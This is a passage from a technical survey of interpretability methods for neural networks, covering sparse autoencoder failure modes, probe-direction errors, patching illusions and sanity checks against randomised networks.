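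Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to encode a blue square, while a dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the six parts are closer to what the model represents.

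To look for such merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

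*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, groups splitting with a related failure called absorption. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one applies. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" by the direction *u* and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length 1. Its activation is then *u* + *v* on "short" and roughly *u* on other words beginning with S.

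| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first feature | *u* | *u* |
| Direction of the second feature | *v* | (*u* + *v*)/√2 |
| Features active on "short" | Both | Second only |
| Sum of feature values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can switch off the first feature on "short" by using the weights *u* − *v*, which give a score of 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the FVU is zero and does not reveal the problem. The absorbed version has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. An explainer will probably still label the first feature "words beginning with S", because it is given mainly passages where the feature is active. An attribution graph for "short" will lack that feature, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model did not use the word's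 first letter.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

In a 2025 study cited by Delisle and Tan, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights, and only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for five other models, 47% to 63% of features recurred, counting a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other dictionary. These SAEs were fairly small, and the rate probably depends on size and training.

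They also cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even when the individual features do not. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same subspace with different features. This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but later stages usually attach labels and attribution scores to individual features, which may differ between dictionaries.

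SAEs of different sizes also learn different features. Leask and colleagues test for this with a method called stitching, in which they add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check whether reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose more than the larger one's.

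Massive activations make the problem worse for the features that seem most important. Suppose an activation is 10*v*, where *v* is the direction of PC1. A single feature along *v* with the value 10 rebuilds it exactly. For any direction *u* perpendicular to *v*, so do two features along (*v* + *u*)/√2 and (*v* − *u*)/√2, each with the value 7.07, because their *u* parts cancel. There are therefore infinitely many solutions, and TopK doesn't favor any of them as long as it has enough active features. A penalty on feature values favors the single feature, because its value is 10 while the values of the pair add up to 14.1.

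Removing one of the paired features leaves 5*v* − 5*u*, which introduces a large error along *u*. This error worsens the model's predictions, so the feature looks important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside PC1 and reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

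This error also affects later stages. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. They never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking, the success rates rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. They used the same dictionary, so the improvement came entirely from choosing different features. Other errors may also have kept these rates low, since the same procedure succeeded 64% to 65% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, where the ranking was reliable from the start.

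An alternative is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the rate stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the ordinary dependence on the seed remains.

### From reconstruction error to attribution error

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a limit on how much reconstruction error can affect the next stage. Let *g* be the part of the network after the dictionary's layer, so the original output is *g*(*x*) and the output from the reconstruction is *g*(*x̂*). The fidelity error is the root-mean-square difference between these outputs, and the reconstruction error here is the root-mean-square distance between *x* and *x̂*.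 The main assumption is that a change in the activation can change the output by at most a constant *L* times as much. Then ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x̂*‖ for every input, and averaging the squares gives

fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

If *g* is a single linear layer, *L* is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and it can be computed from the weights. For a deeper network, the product of the layers' constants is a valid choice of *L* but may be far larger than necessary. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024.

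Attribution adds another step. The scores of a dictionary's features describe *g*(*x̂*), not the original model's output *g*(*x*), and they may not add up exactly even to *g*(*x̂*). Kůr and colleagues call this second gap the additivity error, and show that

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error,

where the attribution error is the difference between *g*(*x*) and the sum of a baseline and all the scores. If the decoder and *g* are both linear apart from a constant, the additivity error is zero for gradient times input and for the effects of adding or removing one feature at a time. The attribution error then equals the fidelity error.

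If they aren't linear, the additivity error is at most *M* times the root mean square of ‖*f*‖², where *M* measures how quickly the gradient can change. This bound requires a smooth function. A ReLU network generally has no finite *M* because its gradient jumps.

Kůr and colleagues tested the limits on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five kinds of dictionary. The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of its limit just before the final layer, and 9% to 11% after the last residual stage, slightly earlier in the network. Using the limit as an estimate would therefore overstate the error about fourfold at the first point and tenfold at the second. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the final layer was not very sensitive to, and at the earlier point, errors from different parts of the image also partly cancelled out.

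With the four linear decoders, the attribution error equalled the fidelity error, as the theory predicts. With a ReLU decoder, the limit was several hundred times too large and relied on a sampled estimate of *M*. Everything after the dictionary was linear at both points in the network, and the dictionaries had only 5 to 50 features, so the experiment shows little about how tight the limit would be in the middle of a language model, where errors also pass through many more layers.

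The limit also applies only to the total of the scores. Two scores that are wrong by +1 and −1 still give the right total, and the theorem does not rule out splitting or absorption. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in the language model Gemma-3 1B on three simple tasks, and measures how often predictions from the features get the direction of a change in behaviour wrong. This error rate had a correlation of between −0.11 and −0.01 with the FVU, so choosing the SAE with the lowest FVU would not have helped with these tasks. It correlated more strongly, at 0.27 to 0.43, with a direct measure of how badly the features' separate effects predict their combined effect.

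### One dictionary on top of another

One way to group features such as "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle" is to train a second SAE on the first SAE's feature values. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can fail when the second SAE is sparser than the first.

Suppose the first SAE activates up to six of its *n* features on each input, and the second must rebuild their values from only two active features out of a smaller total, *m*. If *n* is large enough, no second SAE can do this accurately for every combination. The proof assumes that the second SAE's feature values are bounded and that its decoder can't turn tiny differences in them into huge differences in output.

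There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six features from 1,000, but only 124,750 ways to choose two from 500. The values of the two active features can carry some extra information, but the assumptions limit how much. Different combinations therefore end up with nearly the same code, and the decoder can't distinguish them.

The theorem covers every possible combination, but real inputs use only a small fraction of them, so Zhao and colleagues present it as one way stacking can fail, not as proof that it always does. They also tested stacked SAEs on three models that process both images and text, using four sets of images. They scored each SAE by how similar the lower-level features in each group were, with 1 as the maximum. Stacked SAEs averaged 0.39, and their own method, SAE++, averaged 0.89. This supports using SAE++, but the score measures how coherent the groups are, not reconstruction,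 which is the subject of the theorem.

SAE++ trains its second SAE on the first one's feature directions instead of its activation values, so the second SAE doesn't have to compress every combination of active features. Leask and colleagues used the same kind of input for their second SAE, but Zhao and colleagues trained both levels together, which gave more coherent groups than training them separately. Errors in the first level still matter, because a group built from features that change with the random seed will probably change too.

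### What ensembles repair

If each SAE finds a different subset of the features, training several seems a natural remedy. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tests two ways of combining them. Bagging trains SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on the error left by the ones before it, and sums their reconstructions. Both methods produce the equivalent of one large dictionary containing all of the SAEs' features.

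One study compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that had the same total number of features. Stability is the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in other training runs.

| Language model | Measure | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance unexplained | 5.4% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| | Stability | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | Variance unexplained | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
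| | Stability | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Variance unexplained | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| | Stability | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Bagging reduces the part of the reconstruction error that varies with the starting weights, but not the part that all eight SAEs share. Boosting can reduce the shared part because it trains directly on the remaining error. Boosting's low error doesn't contradict the persistent error that Engels and colleagues found, because that error stayed constant only for a fixed number of active features, and an ensemble of eight SAEs activates many more.

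Part of the gain in stability over a single ordinary SAE comes from each run containing eight times as many candidate features, which makes a close match for any given feature more likely. But the large SAE has just as many candidates and still scores much lower on stability.

Ensembles are less useful when a later stage has to act on individual features. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions by switching off the 20 features most associated with gender. They measured the improvement as a percentage of what unbiased training data would have achieved. Across four pairs of professions, the large SAE achieved 0.6% to 4.7%, boosting 1.3% to 6.6%, and bagging 0.3% to 2.1%. They suggest that bagging did worst because its ensemble contains many near-copies of the same gender features, so switching off 20 leaves others active. Ensembles are also unlikely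 to prevent absorption, because the same sparsity penalty encourages it in every member.

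## Probes that feed or follow other methods

A probe can follow a dictionary, as in the probe pipeline, or it can come first and supply a direction that later methods use to steer the model, explain its behaviour or label data. The probe must predict well in both cases, but when it comes first, its direction must also be correct.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activations *h* from one layer and labels each 1 or 0 for some property, such as whether a statement is true. Logistic regression then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

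*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

close to 1 for the positive examples and 0 for the negative ones. A common test score is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher *p* than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

Even a high AUC doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a tiny network that turns a number *x* into three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). It then adds 0 times the first unit, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so its output is *x*. A probe on the first unit recovers *x* perfectly, but changing that unit never changes the output.

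The evidence from language models is less clean. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direction that reveals the truth perfectly while a model deals with allies and rivals. Small pushes along it had no consistent effect on how often the model told rivals the truth. That rate was already zero, however, so the test could only have detected an increase. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the probe's confidence in a case had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering on it. Failed steering doesn't prove that a model ignores a property, because the direction or the size of the push may be wrong. (Control tasks with random labels address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself.)

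### Probes on dictionary features

If dictionary features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses them might work with fewer or noisier examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. They took the last token's activation from one layer of Gemma-2-9B and passed it through an SAE. They then fitted logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

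For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUC. They did this once with the ordinary methods alone and once with SAE probes added. This is a fair test of what a practitioner would gain, because practitioners can't use test data to choose a method. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because a method sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

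SAE probes also brought no average gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels were randomly flipped, which makes validation scores unreliable, a direct comparison with logistic regression also showed no average gain. On eight datasets whose test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse. One feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. The label was accurate for the English training text but did not indicate that the feature would work less well on French.

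Earlier results that favoured SAE probes may be partly due to weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use each feature's maximum over all tokens, the probes' win rate against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to weak baselines, since the studies also differ in features and classifiers.

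Later work has also found that probes outperform SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic activations with known features, ordinary probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Noise in language-model tests therefore can't fully explain the gap. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the tests for that property. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it could combine all 256 dimensions.

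The remaining argument for SAE probes is that their parts are readable, which did help to expose a shortcut. On a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation. It could separate the two classes because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, pointed to punctuation too. Feature labels can also mislead. A feature that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone relying on the label would misunderstand what the probe detects.

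### What tilts a probe's direction

Suppose that a property has a true direction, along which the activation moves when only that property changes. The difference between the average activations of the two classes, Δμ, is a natural estimate of it. The best probe generally points elsewhere. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, start from the standard formula

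*w* ∝ Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δμ,

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. The formula tilts *w* so that this variation cancels. For example, let a two-number activation be (*s* + 3*n*, 4*n*), where *s* is the property and *n* is unrelated noise. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8*s* + 2.4*n* − 2.4*n* = 0.8*s*, a perfect reading. But *s* moves the activation along (1, 0), so this perfect probe has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true direction.

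Label noise works differently. If labels flip at random at a rate ε in two equally large classes, Δμ shrinks to (1 − 2ε)Δμ but on average keeps its direction. The harm comes from sampling error, which doesn't shrink with it. With *d* dimensions, *n* examples per class, a standard deviation of σ in each dimension and a true difference of length *D*,

cos² ≈ (1 − 2ε)²*D*² / ((1 − 2ε)²*D*² + 2*d*σ²/*n*).

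For *d* = 4,000, *n* = 2,000, σ = 1 and *D* = 4, the cosine is about 0.89 with clean labels and 0.71 with a quarter of them flipped. More data reduces this random error, but not systematic mistakes, such as annotators accepting one kind of ungrammatical sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers measured the effect of label noise on AUC, but not on the probe's direction.

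Correlated properties also cause a systematic tilt. Suppose truth and a confident tone move the activation equally far in perpendicular directions. If seven-eighths of the true statements are confident and seven-eighths of the false ones are not, Δμ points along truth plus 0.75 times confidence, which again gives a cosine of 0.8. A trained probe can use the exceptions to reduce the tilt, but without exceptions no method can separate the two properties.

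The error may not show until the data change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe fitted only in dealings with allies failed completely at one layer, while one fitted on a mixture still recovered the truth. Generated training data can also introduce a shift. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten real examples plus imitations written by a language model. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes had begun to detect the imitations' style.

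### What a tilted direction does to the next stage

If a probe direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, its component along the true direction has length 0.8 and its perpendicular component has length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So 64% of its squared length lies along the true direction and 36% lies in other directions. Any later intervention that uses the probe direction will also change the model's activations along those other directions.

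The effect of steering along an imperfect probe direction depends on how sensitive the model's output is to each component of that direction. Suppose the probe's unit direction has a component of 0.8 along the property's true direction and 0.6 perpendicular to it. If the output rises by *a* per unit along the true direction and by *c* per unit along the perpendicular one, steering by one unit along the probe direction changes the output by 0.8*a* + 0.6*c*. With *c* = 0, the effect is 20% too weak. With *c* = −2*a*, the change is −0.4*a*, so steering towards the property lowers the output when it should raise it. Gradient attribution to the probe direction contains the same sum, so it credits the property with the effects of the perpendicular component.

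The tilt affects the result twice when an intervention both reads and writes along the probe direction. Erasing that direction from an activation that lies entirely along the true one removes only 64% of the property and adds a component perpendicular to the true direction, 0.48 times as long as the original activation. If the next stage uses the probe to label data, the tilt causes systematic errors in the labels. A detector trained on labels from the punctuation feature, for example, would learn to detect full stops.

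Sadeghi and Becker compared probe directions with Δμ for steering three language models. They applied each direction at a strength that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, so that none would steer better just because it was applied more strongly. The best truthfulness probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 but steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as Δμ. How much steering strength is lost by reusing a probe therefore depends on the concept and can't be predicted from the probe's AUC.

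Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain part of the gap by splitting the effect of a small push *v* on a concept's probability into three factors:

effect ≈ sd(*Jv*) × sd(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*).

Here *Jv* is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens, and *r* marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures whether the push changes the output, the second whether the context allows for the concept, and the third whether the change favours the concept's tokens. Across 50 concepts and four models, a low first factor cut the effect by 84% and a low second factor cut it by 95%, while a low third factor could reverse it.

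In one study, restricting probes to directions that the output is sensitive to improved steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently gained a little accuracy from directions that have little effect on the output. The study also gives reason to doubt that a concept has one true direction. The direction that best promotes a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, so a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an average direction may overstate how well a probe fits a particular text.

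Intervening on a target direction can also disrupt other computation that the task needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* estimates that its target direction shared 88% of its signal with such computation. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Since accurate directions may steer badly, researchers sometimes choose a direction by its effect instead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does so through patching, which runs the model on input B but copies part of an activation from input A. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patched activation is

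*h*<sub>B</sub> + (*v* · *h*<sub>A</sub> − *v* · *h*<sub>B</sub>)*v*.

DAS adjusts *v* until the output behaves as A requires. Makelov and colleagues show that this can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use. Such a direction is the sum of two others. One is disconnected, meaning its value differs between A and B but can't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning its value could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching their sum does, because the difference in the disconnected part changes the value of the dormant part.

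In the tiny network, *x* = 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching from *x* = 5 along the sum of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 1, and no real input sets the second unit to 2. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other researchers have found that patching, DAS and SAE reconstructions commonly push activations away from their natural values.

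Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They trained DAS to find the direction that encodes the order of the two names, searching first the hidden units of an MLP layer to which earlier work had assigned no significant role and, separately, the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the drop in the model's preference for the correct name. A drop of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

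| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when a part that can't influence the output was removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Many such directions can exist because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from the output. The residual direction passed the same checks. Its cosine with the direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive was 0.78, yet its effect was larger than that direction's 111.5%, so a difference in angle of this size doesn't necessarily weaken an intervention.

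### The reply and what followed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations usually overlap with disconnected directions, so removing the overlap can make a good explanation look wrong. In the tiny network, the third unit is the obvious carrier of *x* but keeps only 20% of its effect after the removal.

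That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it keeps the full effect, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, more than the correct one. The test therefore fails to distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

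Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components carry the signal and that three shifts of that size combined would change the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one answer.

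Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a measurement that doesn't depend on the label. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. By this rule, if one MLP direction contributes 46.7% and the whole layer contributes −8%, the rest of the layer must contribute about −55%. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole because it leaves out the parts with the opposite effect.

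The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects and so favours such parts. Retraining DAS to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), so an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether these effects are illusions or, as Wu and colleagues prefer, evidence of latent structure.

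A pipeline that uses DAS to locate a computation risks producing a long list of false locations. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect, and DAS produced such an effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, but a later stage that accepted any detectable effect would include all 4,300 places.

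## Tests against randomised networks

Researchers can rarely check saliency maps, dictionary features or probe directions against a known right answer. Comparison with a randomly weighted network is a partial substitute, because that network has learned nothing. If an explanation method produces much the same output for a trained network and a randomised one, that output can't be evidence about what training produced.

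Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose someone receives an explanation *e* without knowing which network it came from. Then

P(trained | *e*) / P(random | *e*) = [P(*e* | trained) / P(*e* | random)] × the odds before seeing *e*.

If both networks are equally likely to yield *e*, the fraction in brackets is 1 and *e* is no evidence about which network produced it. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the output depends on the weights in some way, and even a method that printed the sum of all the weights would pass.

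### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two experiments. In the first, they computed a saliency map for an image, replaced the weights of the network's top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. They ran this cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and repeated the experiment on smaller networks for digits and clothing. Randomising a single layer while leaving the others trained gave similar results.

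In the other experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffling destroyed any relationship between images and labels. If a map shows how a classifier connects images with their labels, the map should change when the labels are random.

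| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

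Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Both failing methods produce maps that look like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine nearest ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even random weights produce a map of edges. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may wrongly conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise birds.

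The mixed result in the third row comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose a digit covers a fifth of an image, with ink pixels equal to 1 and background pixels equal to 0. Suppose also that the gradients of two unrelated networks are independent draws from a normal distribution. The networks' gradient-times-input maps then have a correlation of 0. Taking absolute values first, as many displays do, raises the correlation to about 0.58, because both maps are zero on the same background. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in Inception v3. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high.

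### Objections to the saliency test

The choice of task may explain some of the failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network may highlight the same pixels as the map for a random one. They designed tasks without this overlap. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks, and with the paired photographs it highlighted the one that determined the label.

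Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. These examples don't make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If a trained and a random network yield the same map of a centred digit, the map can't be used to tell the networks apart, even if it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that a test that both plain gradients and guided backpropagation can pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

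The similarity measure is another weak point. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures in the original experiments. For matching patches *A* and *B* of two maps, it includes the factor

(2σ<sub>*AB*</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>*A*</sub>² + σ<sub>*B*</sub>² + *C*),

where σ<sub>*AB*</sub> is the covariance of the patches, σ<sub>*A*</sub>² and σ<sub>*B*</sub>² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A low SSIM counts as a good result here, so a program that drew fresh noise for every network would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

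Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test's ranking of methods with the results of an occlusion test, which replaces patches of an image with blurred copies and checks whether the output changes most where the map has high scores. In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking.

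Their remaining objection is to randomising the upper layers first. Write the network as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower part and *g* the upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, *g* can't either, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after *g* is randomised, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of the image classifier ResNet-34, its output scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. This argument applies to the early steps of the cascade but not to its end, where φ is random too and guided backpropagation still showed no change.

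In 2023 Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the image to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The other randomises all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, so it needs no similarity measure or choice of order. The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade with absolute rank correlation, finds low similarity, and takes this to suggest that its maps show what the model sees, but the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

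### Dictionaries trained on random networks

For sparse dictionaries, researchers have mostly compared quality scores instead of the features themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on three kinds of random network: the model before training, the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and the same noise-filled model with the trained token embeddings kept. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token never had the same representation twice.

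An explainer described 100 features from each SAE. A scorer then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the AUC curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by other researchers that such scores separate trained from random networks when the networks have a single layer.

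The structure of text probably explains why SAEs find interpretable features in random networks. A random network is still a fixed function, so the same word produces similar activations each time. If the embeddings are sparse combinations of directions, *x* = *Dz* with few non-zero entries in *z*, then a layer of random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse code with different directions. An SAE can recover that code and learn features for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random layers with ReLUs may also make the data sparser, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in language models.

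The features do differ between the networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over tokens with the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>t</sub>* log *p<sub>t</sub>*,

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, and some features had both a high entropy and a good description. In random networks it stayed lower. The dictionary therefore contains information about training that the usual score doesn't reflect, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

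A later stage can still obscure the difference between trained and random networks. One feature from a random network was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only that description would think the network had learned an abstract concept.

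### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. They froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random weights, or trained the decoder while keeping each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. If these restricted dictionaries score as well as a normal SAE, a high score doesn't show that the SAE learned the right features.

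The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy uses the single feature that best separates two classes, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
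|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near its starting point | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

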